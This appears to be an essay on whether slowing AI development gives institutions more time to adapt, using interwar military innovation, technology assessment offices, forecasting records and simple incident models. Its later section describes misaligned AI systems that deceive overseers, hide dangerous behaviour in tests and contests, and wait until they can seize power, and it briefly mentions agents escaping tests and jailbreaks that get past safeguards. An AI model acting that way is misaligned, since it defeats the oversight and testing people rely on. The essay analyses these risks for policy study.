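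Murray and Allan Millett, in *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), brought together studies of the seven major military powers. The table draws mainly on Murray's lectures about that work:

| Force | Ready before it fought | Learned in combat |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy carriers | Large air groups, aviators in command, years of games and exercises | To build the fleet around carriers |
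| US Marines | A landing manual (1934) and many practice landings | How costly it was to attack a well-defended island |
| German tank divisions | A doctrine that combined tanks with other arms | That the divisions had too many tanks for their infantry |
| British armoured divisions | Formations made up almost entirely of tanks | To fight with infantry and artillery |
| British Fighter Command | Radar, modern fighters and a control system | Better flying formations |
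| US Army bombers | Heavy bombers and a theory of precision bombing | That bombers needed fighters to protect them |

Murray thinks forces did better when they had a particular enemy in mind. The US Navy planned for war with Japan, so it had to work out practical questions of range, fuel and island bases across the Pacific. American bomber officers had no particular enemy in mind and modeled their targets on their own country's economy, which turned out to have different weak points from Germany's.

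Fighter Command is the best case for civilian intervention. Neville Chamberlain's government gave priority to fighters, largely against the advice of the Royal Air Force (RAF). Hugh Dowding had funded the first radar experiments in 1935 as the RAF's head of research, and he then ran Fighter Command. Its air defence system built on defences from 1918, but it was ready for the Battle of Britain in 1940, about five years after the radar experiments and far sooner than the generation Rosen describes.

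### Learning from other people's wars

Armies can also learn from wars they aren't fighting. In 1915 British and allied troops tried to invade the Ottoman Empire at Gallipoli and failed, with heavy losses. Many officers concluded that nobody could land against a modern defence. The US Marine Corps, which had not fought there, studied what the invaders might have done differently. Between the mid-1920s and the 1930s, its schools increased the share of teaching time spent on landings from 25 to 60 per cent. Britain learned less from its own defeat. In 1938 a British admiral reported that the navy could not imagine any particular landing operation of this kind.

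American bomber commanders missed a similar opportunity. They had almost three years to watch others fight before joining the air war over Europe in 1942. The Battle of Britain showed that an air force has to defeat enemy fighters before it can do much else, but the commanders thought this did not apply to their own, better-armed bombers. They changed their minds only after losing 60 bombers in each of two raids on Schweinfurt, Germany, in 1943.

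The best-known modern example is the US Army's response to the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Egyptian infantry destroyed many Israeli tanks with guided missiles, especially tanks that attacked without infantry or artillery support. In less than three weeks, the two sides together lost more tanks and guns than the US Army kept in Europe. General William DePuy, who ran the army's new Training and Doctrine Command, sent officers to Israel to interview commanders and examine the battlefields. He used their findings in a new operations manual in 1976, which told commanders how to win the first battle of a war while outnumbered. Many officers thought the manual too defensive, and the army replaced it in 1982.

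The US Army's reforms after the 1973 Arab-Israeli War don't fit neatly into either the crisis view or steady learning. No American unit had lost a battle in that war, so no angry public demanded reform. But the evidence came from real fighting, and the army could not have produced it through routine work. It also helped that the army already had a staff whose job was to study such evidence. We shouldn't give the war all the credit, because the US had just failed in Vietnam, and some historians think DePuy already held most of the views behind the reforms and used Israel's experience to persuade others.

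American forces later created some of the feedback that peacetime lacks by building training ranges with instruments that recorded what each unit did. Officers could then see their mistakes without anyone dying. Murray thinks this clearly improved the forces' performance in the 1991 Gulf War.

### Doubts about the cases

Only combat can show whether a peacetime reform succeeded, as an article in Military Strategy Magazine points out, and the answer may depend on when the war happens and how long it lasts. The German army looked brilliant in the summer of 1940 and much less so by 1943. Because scholars study reforms after the war, they already know the result when they choose which peacetime decisions to explain.

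Studies of military innovation also tend to focus on successes. Kuo cites a 2006 review by Adam Grissom, who found that researchers counted a reform as an innovation only if it had made an army more effective. Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the American armed forces and said he found none. The bomber doctrine looks like a possible case, although the bombers did help wreck the German war economy after their commanders changed methods. If harmful reforms are common, another year without a crisis may give an institution more time to make a mistake.

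A visible rival is clearly not enough to make armed forces innovate in peacetime. The burst theorist can argue, with some justification, that a rival is a kind of standing crisis, so these armies never had a truly quiet year. Fighter Command, for example, grew fastest when Germany was rearming. But MIT OpenCourseWare notes that armed forces compete harder in peacetime if their country is more exposed, and that this doesn't necessarily make them innovate. France faced the same rival as Britain and shared a land border with it. In 1936 its army commander required officers to get approval before publishing anything on military subjects, and one of them later recalled "a profound silence" until the defeat of 1940. The US Navy, by contrast, did some of its best work on carriers in the 1920s, when war with Japan was a fairly distant prospect.

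### How armies turned time into adaptation

Each of these forces had about twenty years between the wars. Those that used the time well chose a specific problem and tested their solutions in exercises that could prove them wrong, and their senior officers changed plans when that happened. Britain's tank forces ran such exercises, but senior officers did not change their plans in response. Continuity of leadership also helped. Moffett ran naval aviation for twelve years, long enough to see ideas go through many rounds of testing.

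The US Navy held 21 major fleet exercises between 1923 and 1940, a little more than one a year. At that rate, a one-year slowdown in AI would give a regulator or developer time for perhaps one or two comparable rounds. It could rehearse its response to an AI agent escaping from a test, revise the plan, and rehearse again. One year is much less than the generation Rosen describes, but the carrier rule suggests that governments can save time by retraining senior staff instead of waiting for junior specialists to rise. As with near misses, it would help to define failure beforehand, since the British tank officers explained away their bad results.

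## The record of technology assessment and foresight bodies

The US Navy's war games were useful because officers knew which enemy they were preparing for. Governments have also tried to predict the effects of civilian technologies, which is harder because nobody knows in advance what to prepare for. If their forecasts are good enough and officials act on them, institutions can adapt before anyone is hurt.

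The British scholar David Collingridge doubted that this could work. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described what people now call the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early in a technology's life, society can change its course easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, whose main worry was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

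Collingridge wanted governments to limit the damage from mistakes by favouring technologies that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available, rather than by forecasting better. Technology assessment takes the opposite approach and tries to discover the effects sooner.

AI is a slightly easier case than the car, because developers release a series of models. If the releases are far enough apart, people can use what they learn from one model to shape the next before anyone depends on it.

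### The Office of Technology Assessment

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it early indications of the likely good and bad effects of technology. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw it. Congressional committees requested studies, and staff typically spent a year or two on each one with help from outside experts. The reports set out options without recommending one. The OTA had produced about 750 studies when it closed on 29 September 1995. Its website, *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, holds over 100,000 pages of the office's work.

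Most evaluations of the OTA have considered its influence rather than its accuracy, partly because a list of options and their likely consequences rarely turns out to be plainly false. One of its firmer judgements has held up well. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, wrote for the OTA that a near-perfect space-based defence against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to be a basis for policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but outside reviewers supported it, and the US has never built such a defence.

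The OTA's influence is harder to judge. In 1983 it reported little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them. But unions had also campaigned against the tests. The OTA also published a survey of genetic testing by employers in 1983, 25 years before Congress outlawed genetic discrimination.

The OTA never fully settled whether its job was to give Congress early warning or to answer its committees' questions. The encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment* says some critics found the early office a stark disappointment. Its second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities, including space technology and the effects of technology on inflation. This was closer to early warning, but the committees wanted answers to their own questions, and he soon left. His successor, John Gibbons,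 worked closely with the committees for over a decade. The political scientist Bruce Bimber later argued that the OTA had survived by staying neutral. Neutrality made it useful to many members of Congress, but few needed it enough to defend it.

In 1994 Republicans won both chambers after promising to cut spending, including Congress's own. They then stopped funding the OTA, which cost about $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so a permanent place in law did not protect the OTA. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports continuing doubts, particularly among conservatives, about the OTA's effectiveness and political baggage. An accurate OTA report on missile defence probably added to that baggage.

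### Successors in Europe and Washington

Several European parliaments set up their own versions, which differ mainly in who does the work:

| Body | Started | Who does the assessing | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, US | 1972 | Permanent staff with expert panels | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| Parliamentary office (OPECST), France | 1983 | Members of both chambers | Still active |
| Board of Technology, Denmark | 1985 | Staff, experts and panels of ordinary citizens | Lost its state grant and became a foundation in 2012 |
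| Parliamentary office (POST), UK | 1989 | A small staff writing short briefings | Still active |
| Office at the Bundestag (TAB), Germany | 1990 | A research institute under contract | Still active |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), US | 2002 | Staff of Congress's audit agency | Expanded from 2019 |

France has the best example of an assessment that led to a law. In 1990, after local protests, the government halted its search for an underground site for nuclear waste, and the parliamentary office asked one of its members, Christian Bataille, to study the problem. Parliament passed a law based largely on his work in December 1991. It required 15 years of research into three ways of handling the waste, after which Parliament would return to the question. In 2006, Parliament chose deep underground storage. It probably helped that a legislator had done the study, though protests had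 already forced the subject onto the agenda.

The GAO produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, less than one a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's history (Sargent 2020). The OTA had averaged more than 30 studies a year. In 2019 the GAO opened a dedicated science office and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140. In a review that year, the National Academy of Public Administration advised Congress to strengthen the GAO and the Congressional Research Service. The Academy did not consider reviving the OTA, because Congress had already spent years building up the GAO's work.

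The GAO published an assessment of AI in 2018, over four years before ChatGPT's release. So Congress had some early analysis, but it passed no major AI law in those years.

### Late lessons from early warnings

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, studied how governments had responded to much older warnings. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, covers 14 hazards and dates the first credible warning of each. For asbestos and CFCs, we can compare those dates with the first significant government action:

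| Hazard | First warning | First significant action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, by a British factory inspector | 1931, British rules on dust in asbestos factories | 33 years |
| CFCs | 1974, by Molina and Rowland | 1978, US ban on most CFC spray cans | 4 years |

The inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that the dust contained jagged, glass-like particles when examined under a microscope. Where it hung in the air of a room, she wrote, "the effects have been found to be injurious as might have been expected". David Gee of the agency quotes her in slides for the ESRC Festival of Social Science. The 1931 rules covered only some factory work, and Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group, puts the expected death toll in six west European countries at 500,000 by 2029 in *The Precautionary Principle*.

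Scientists were much less certain about CFCs in 1978 than doctors were about asbestos in 1931, yet the US government acted far sooner on CFCs. Spray cans were an easy first step because manufacturers had other propellants and many consumers had already stopped buying CFC sprays. Asbestos had few good substitutes in some uses, and the disease often appeared decades after workers breathed the dust. The European Environment Agency's more general explanation for delay is that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of inaction are vague, widely spread and far off.

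These cases can't show how often to believe a warning. The European Environment Agency chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists already understood, so nearly every warning on its list had come true. The agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), tried to correct this with a chapter on 88 warnings that critics had called false, and judged that only four were. That is reassuring, but both lists leave out false alarms that everyone has forgotten.

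Governments sometimes act before damage occurs. According to PreventionWeb, a UN-run website on disaster risk, five of the stories in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* show the benefits of responding quickly. But in 2013 the agency made the general judgement, without measuring it, that the world had become faster at adopting technology and slower to act on complex problems.

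### Wrong forecasts and ignored ones

Foresight can fail because the forecast is wrong. In February 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed an American soldier, and health officials feared a repeat of 1918. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people by the end of the year. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some vaccinated people developed a form of paralysis.

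Foresight can also fail when the forecast is right but nobody acts on it. In January 2013 the German government sent the Bundestag a scenario, prepared with its public health institute, in which a coronavirus related to SARS spread from Asia to Germany and demand for protective equipment exceeded supply. Germany ran short of masks in the spring of 2020.

However, the officials who produced the scenario expected such an event only once every 100 to 1,000 years. Suppose a stockpile of masks would save €3 billion in a pandemic (an invented figure). It would be worth up to €30 million a year if pandemics came once a century, but only €3 million if they came once a millennium. Legislators who ignore an accurate scenario may be responding fairly sensibly to its low estimated probability. That reasoning doesn't apply to asbestos, which was already making workers ill.

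Inaccurate forecasts and ignored forecasts need different remedies. Forecasters can become more accurate over time, without a crisis, by recording their predictions and checking them against results. Getting forecasts acted on requires somebody with both a duty to respond and the power to do so, which time alone will not provide.

### What prompted American AI strategy

Early in American AI policymaking, officials looked ahead, but mostly to AI's benefits. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examined 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had listed as key to its AI strategy. It recorded every event and statistic that officials cited as a reason for action.

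Nearly 96 per cent of the events were classed as "traditional", a category that covers technical advances, adoption by industry and government, and rivalry with other countries. Forty documents mentioned at least one such event. Only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although the press had covered wrongful arrests, biased hiring software and self-driving car crashes. The documents also rarely mentioned public warnings from prominent people such as Stephen Hawking.

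Officials discussed ethics in 57 of the 63 documents, but it was the dominant theme in only 12. Promoting innovation was the dominant theme in 40. The problem officials mentioned most often was the risk of missing out on AI's benefits.

So the government planned for AI without a disaster, which counts against the strong form of the burst view. But the planning produced few specific measures against harm. Schiff suggests that officials preferred problems with technical fixes, such as privacy, and avoided proposals that challenged American attitudes to regulation.

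His evidence has limits. He categorised the documents by himself, and used a looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland's. The documents show which events officials chose to cite, but officials may have had others in mind. The study also ends before the incidents of 2026.

### How expert forecasts of AI have fared

The best evidence on expert forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that asks people for numerical predictions and scores them later. In 2022 it brought together 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. By September 2025 it could score their forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions.

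The group underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4 per cent | 9.3 per cent |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5 per cent | 20.1 per cent |
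| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

These four surprises are closer to one, since faster general progress would raise all the scores together. The same people overestimated green technology. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 were 32 to 60 times too high. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

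The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger panel of 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). This panel also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The model solved five of 15 problems, so a single problem changes the score by almost seven percentage points.

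In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in October. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already passed $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted rapid progress himself, but when he scored his own forecasts, he found that most of the wrong ones were too cautious. He thinks he should have trusted the faster trend that began in 2024 instead of expecting progress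 to slow down again.

A tally made before the deadline is biased towards this conclusion. If AI passes a year-end forecast in July, we know immediately that the forecast was too low, but we can't tell that a forecast was too high until December. The 2022 tournament mostly avoids this problem because its three test-score questions asked about fixed dates.

Some public predictions have instead been too early. By September, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known claims and judged four premature, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its sample isn't representative. Still, experts have underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve, while famous claims have overestimated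 how quickly it would affect jobs. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now.

Forecasts about politics have done worse than technical ones. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checked a scenario that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026, and found that its technical predictions mostly held up but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey about 2025 in which forecasters were about right on test scores but overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI.

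The Collingridge dilemma is about the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects. An agency could plan for next year's AI capabilities by extending a trend line, and would probably do as well as most experts, but it would learn much less about which harms will follow. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how dangerous they thought AI was in the long run, so we can't yet use their records to decide whose warnings to believe.

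Forecasting may become cheaper. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models match superforecasters on its test. But governments also need to ask for forecasts and use them. The research institute RAND ran a public forecasting platform on policy questions from 2024 and closed it in 2026.

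### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to a world technology assessment office for AI. Governments agreed to commission it at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominate expert advisers. An interim edition came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Like the OTA, it summarises the evidence and leaves the choice of policy to governments. The 2025 edition described an "evidence dilemma", close to Collingridge's dilemma, in which officials must either act early on weak evidence or wait for better evidence and risk being too late.

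Governments have done little that we can confidently trace to the report. Its editions appear shortly before international AI summits, but the summits have moved away from AI safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the US and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. The US reportedly declined to back the 2026 edition of the report.

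The findings have had a more promising route into European rules. Bengio also led one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code covers many of the same risks as the report. But the EU had already passed the Act, and we can't separate the report's influence from that of the experts who worked on both.

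In July 2026 a separate UN panel of 40 scientists, co-chaired by Bengio, published its first assessment. Bengio said AI was outpacing "governments' ability to adapt", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments they could no longer say they didn't know. But governments have no duty to answer either panel, whereas the US Department of Transportation has to reply to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days.

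## Whether slower AI development brings more or fewer warning incidents

Governments that do not respond to expert reports may still react to a visible AI failure. The value of a slowdown therefore depends partly on whether it would bring more or fewer warning incidents.

The expected number of incidents at a given capability level is the time spent at that level multiplied by the yearly incident rate. That rate is roughly the amount of use multiplied by the chance that any one use goes visibly wrong. Slower development lengthens the time, but it may also reduce use or make failures rarer.

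### Why there might be more

Suppose developers take three years instead of one to reach the next capability level, and keep selling their current models in the meantime. More people use those models for more purposes, and more criminals work out how to misuse them. Rare faults also have longer to appear. A fault that occurs on average once in ten million tasks has about a 25 per cent chance of occurring in three million tasks, and about a 60 per cent chance in nine million.

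Early failures can be useful. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that if weak models spread widely, people can build up an "immune system" against them, with defences that improve as the models do. If the first model to spread is very strong, people will be unprepared for it.

Pacing doesn't necessarily reduce use, because it can delay new models without restricting existing ones. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would reserve at least 70 per cent of a developer's computing power for customers. In the economist Li Gan's model of the project's options, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), customers get 45 per cent when development runs at full speed. Moving from 45 to 70 per cent would increase customers' computing power by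 more than half. Pacing would then increase both the time spent at each capability level and the amount of use.

However, some incidents don't depend on time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished *state risks*, which accumulate for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from *step risks*, which come with a particular event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of a step risk. The same distinction applies to smaller failures. If an agent escapes during the first tests of a new model, the new model is the cause, and a slowdown only spreads such failures over more years. If half of all incidents come from use and half from new models, tripling the time at each level would only double the number of incidents.

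### Why there might be fewer

Developers usually slow down because they are worried, and worried developers also test more, release models to fewer customers and fix more faults. Some evidence suggests that safeguards reduce misuse. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) examines more than 1,400 *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, which other researchers collected in the year to December 2023. Jailbreaks had been becoming more common, but they became less common after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023. The comparison has no control group, and jailbreaks measure attempts at misuse rather than harm, so this is only weak evidence about serious incidents.

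Visible incidents may also fall more than actual ones. If a company delays a model's release but lets its own staff use it, many failures will happen where outsiders can't see them. Cotra worries that companies will use AI mainly to speed up their own research, so that the rest of the world feels the effects late and suddenly. She and Narayanan disagree about how likely that is, but both support policies that would show outsiders how AI companies use their systems internally.

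Caution in one country also can't prevent incidents in others. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan assumes that a rival six months behind would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely. On that assumption, if the leading country held back for three years, foreign models would probably produce many of the warnings in the last two years.

### A simple model of incidents

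We can put these arguments together by treating visible incidents as a *Poisson process*, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If r is the rate per year and t the number of years, the chance of at least one incident is:

P = 1 − e⁻ʳᵗ

Suppose that at some capability level, serious public incidents happen once every two years on average, so r is 0.5. AI stays at that level for one year at the normal pace and for three years in a slowdown. In a careful slowdown, safeguards and limited deployment also cut the yearly rate to a sixth of its normal value. All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the rates.

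| | Years at the level | Incidents per year | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 39 per cent |
| Slowdown, same rate | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 78 per cent |
| Careful slowdown | 3 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 22 per cent |

A slowdown that triples the time AI development takes brings more warning incidents in total unless it cuts the yearly rate of incidents by more than two-thirds. Better testing alone might not cut the rate that much, but better testing and a sharp cut in deployment together could.

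The result also depends on the starting rate, and the events of 2026 suggest that one incident every two years may be too low. If the true rate is three a year, a normal year has a 95 per cent chance of at least one incident, and a careful slowdown still has a 78 per cent chance. We would then probably get a warning on any of the three paths, and the slowdown would mainly affect how many we got.

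The rate of incidents may also fall gradually during a slowdown. Gan assumes that a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36 per cent of what it was. Gan chose that figure to match the AI Futures Project's judgements about the risk of catastrophe, so it isn't an estimate for smaller incidents. But if the rate of incidents started at 0.5 a year and fell that quickly, the expected number would be 0.31 after one year and 0.46 after three, and it would never pass 0.48 however long the slowdown lasted. A slowdown would then bring more warnings, but most of them would come early.

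The assumption that incidents are independent is questionable. Cebrian and colleagues make it when they simulate reports of AI risks, with monthly averages of 25 from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. Independence is less plausible for serious incidents, because one flaw can affect many customers and one attacker can inspire others. If incidents cluster, the chance of seeing at least one is lower than the table shows for the same average number.

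### From incidents to adaptation

The burst view and the steady-learning view disagree about how much adaptation each incident and each year produces. We can express this in a simple formula, again with invented numbers:

adaptation = s × years + 4 × expected incidents

Here s is the steady rate at which routine work produces adaptation, in units per year. Each incident adds 4 units. Someone who thinks institutions adapt mostly in bursts would choose a low value for s, such as 0.1, and someone who believes in steady learning might choose 1.

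| | Adaptation if s = 0.1 | Adaptation if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 2.1 | 3 |
| Slowdown, same rate | 6.3 | 9 |
| Careful slowdown | 1.3 | 4 |

If slower development leaves the rate of incidents unchanged, it triples adaptation on either view. The views differ only on the careful slowdown. Three careful years produce less adaptation than one normal year if s is 0.1, as the burst theorist would fear, and more if s is 1. The two paths produce equal adaptation when s is 0.5, meaning that eight years of routine work achieve as much as one incident.

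Limited deployment could also reduce the steady rate s, since people learn partly by using the systems. If s fell from 1 to 0.5, the careful slowdown would yield 2.5 units, less than the 3 from a normal year.

The 4 units per incident depend on preparation. If officials use the quiet years to write drafts and train staff, the next incident should produce a larger change. With s at 0.1, the careful slowdown matches the normal year if each incident adds 7.2 units instead of 4. This 80 per cent increase seems achievable if legislators would otherwise have to design a remedy from scratch. Preparation might have little effect if other conditions are missing, as they were in the COVID-19 pandemic.

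The formula leaves out harm, so more adaptation doesn't necessarily mean a better outcome. Suppose that one in twenty incidents is a catastrophe rather than a warning. The chance of catastrophe is then about 2.5 per cent at the normal pace, 7 per cent in a slowdown with the same rate of incidents, and 1 per cent in a careful slowdown. The path with the most adaptation is also the most dangerous while it lasts. We want institutions to adapt mainly to reduce harm, so relaxing safeguards to get more warnings would be perverse. If an incident does occur, though, we would rather it came from a weaker model.

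### Stored-up computing power

A pause could also shorten the time spent at later capability levels. Companies would probably keep building data centres while they were not allowed to train stronger models, and could use all that computing power when the pause ended. People call this unused capacity an *overhang*.

Gan's model shows how large the effect might be. It covers the period from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything, which the AI Futures Project expects to take 18 months at full speed. A developer's computing power doubles every six months, and four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast. After a year's pause, research would therefore go twice as fast as it did at the start. Gan's equations give these timings:

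| | Total time | Time in the upper half of the capability range |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed throughout | 18 months | 2.9 months |
| One-year pause at the start, then full speed | 23.2 months | 2.1 months |
| Continuous limit on research | 30 months | 3.8 months |

The pause adds a year at the lowest level but removes almost seven months from the levels above it, so society gets more warnings from relatively weak systems and fewer from the most powerful ones. The continuous limit, which holds research to 7.7 per cent of computing power instead of 50 per cent, adds time at every level.

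Gan finds that even if safety research achieves nothing, the early pause reduces the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points from a starting risk of 75 per cent, because the developer spends less time with the most dangerous systems. The continuous limit adds 5.4 points in the same case because it prolongs that time. The pause's benefit depends on the assumption that doubling the speed of development at most doubles the danger per month. If the danger grows faster than that, the sprint after a pause could increase the risk, as people who worry about an overhang expect. When safety research does work, the continuous limit reduces risk by 15 to 71 points across the ten versions of the model that Gan tried.

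Gan counts each month with a dangerous system as a month in which things can go wrong. For adaptation, it also matters that people can learn during that month. If regulators and customers get only two months with systems that outperform them at most intellectual work, they will probably learn very little.

Algorithmic improvements can also pile up. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many known improvements in AI methods researchers could still have found under a cap on computing power, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves roughly every eight months, which would mean a fall of about 95 per cent over three years. A complete ban on large training runs would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat,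 since researchers could not test new methods at full scale.

Even with an overhang, developers could resume in small steps and leave part of their computing power idle or rent it to customers, but they would have strong commercial reasons not to.

### Bostrom's worry about lost learning

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Two of them concern how long people live with weaker AI. A pause could prolong the period in which people face the dangers of existing AI without help from better systems. Hardware and algorithms could also keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends and the world has no chance "to learn from and adapt to living with weaker AI systems".

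He presumably means the intermediate systems that steadier progress would have produced, because people could still use the current ones during a pause. Suppose AI would normally spend a year at each of levels 1, 2 and 3 before reaching level 4. If governments freeze it at level 1 for three years and developers then jump to level 4, society will have three years of experience with level 1 and none with levels 2 and 3. How much that matters depends on how well lessons transfer. A bank that has learned to check for cloned voices is probably better prepared for cloned video, but it may be no better prepared for agents that can run a fraud on their own for a week.

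Critics have replied that we are already learning to live with weaker AI, which would still be around during a pause. That is true, but it doesn't answer the worry about the intermediate levels. Critics also say that a successful pause would cover hardware and algorithms too, and would last until there was broad agreement that it was safe to continue. Such a pause would avoid the problem, but it would be much harder to enforce, because developing algorithms takes far less equipment than training a leading model.

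I think Bostrom's objection applies to a freeze followed by rapid development, not to slower development in general. If AI passes through the same capability levels at half the speed, people spend twice as long with each intermediate system.

Bostrom recommends moving quickly until developers have a system capable of general intelligence, and then perhaps pausing briefly before they deploy it fully. Because researchers could then study the real system, he expects safety research to progress very rapidly for the first weeks or months and fairly quickly for about another year. Researchers would learn a lot during that pause, but the public would learn very little because few outsiders would be using the system. Bostrom says that his list of dangers is brief and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

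### Whether dangerous systems would show themselves

The exposure argument assumes that a dangerous system makes visible mistakes, which some AI safety researchers doubt. They argue that AI systems may learn to deceive people and to judge their own chances of success before they are able to seize power. A misaligned system with those skills would behave well until it was confident it could succeed, so its first serious attempt might succeed without any earlier warning.

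Others expect warnings anyway. A system can misjudge its chances of success, and the first systems to act will tend to be those that overestimate their chances most. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon may act despite poor odds. Researchers may also catch deception in tests. Many incidents also come from human misuse or ordinary error, which a system's ability to hide does not prevent.

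A slowdown has two opposing effects on the number of warning incidents. Researchers have more time to examine each model, so they are more likely to find hidden problems. But if developers replace their models less often, a deceptive model has less reason to act early and expose itself.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that it is hard to predict whether major alarming events will occur. They are more confident that the world isn't prepared to make full use of one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* similarly concludes that quite plausibly no warning will bring an adequate response.

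If AI systems can hide dangerous behaviour, a slowdown without incidents is also weaker evidence that they are safe. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause a visible incident every two years on average. After three years without an incident, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 50 to 18 per cent. If four out of five dangerous models would hide and cause no visible incidents, the chance falls only to 46 per cent. Regulators could easily mistake the second situation for the first.

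Narayanan thinks that if warnings don't come, the most likely reason is that people did not measure enough. He would like governments to repeat contests such as the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated attackers and defenders competed. DARPA, the US military research agency, ended it in 2016. Such contests can provide some of the evidence that an incident would, without hurting anyone, although a system that hides its abilities might hide them in a contest too.

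### The data that would settle it

To find out whether a slowdown brings more or fewer incidents, researchers would need to know how many incidents occur, how much people use the systems involved, and how capable those systems are. They could then calculate the number of incidents per million tasks at each capability level and see whether it falls as people gain experience.

Existing databases mostly provide counts. Cebrian and colleagues used an OECD monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which recorded about 20 a month in 2018, more than 500 a month by late 2023 and a peak of 844 in early 2024. The peak is roughly forty times the 2018 level, but the counts aren't adjusted for growth in AI use. The researchers' projections for 2030 range from fewer incidents than in 2024 to more than 2,500 a month.

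No public database appears to record both use and capability. California's self-driving reports come closest, since they include miles driven. Cebrian and colleagues analysed a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. An automatic or human check had marked more than 150,000 of them, or about 15 per cent, as toxic, but a toxic conversation is very different from a warning incident. Developers have much better figures on how people use their models, and could publish them in aggregate.

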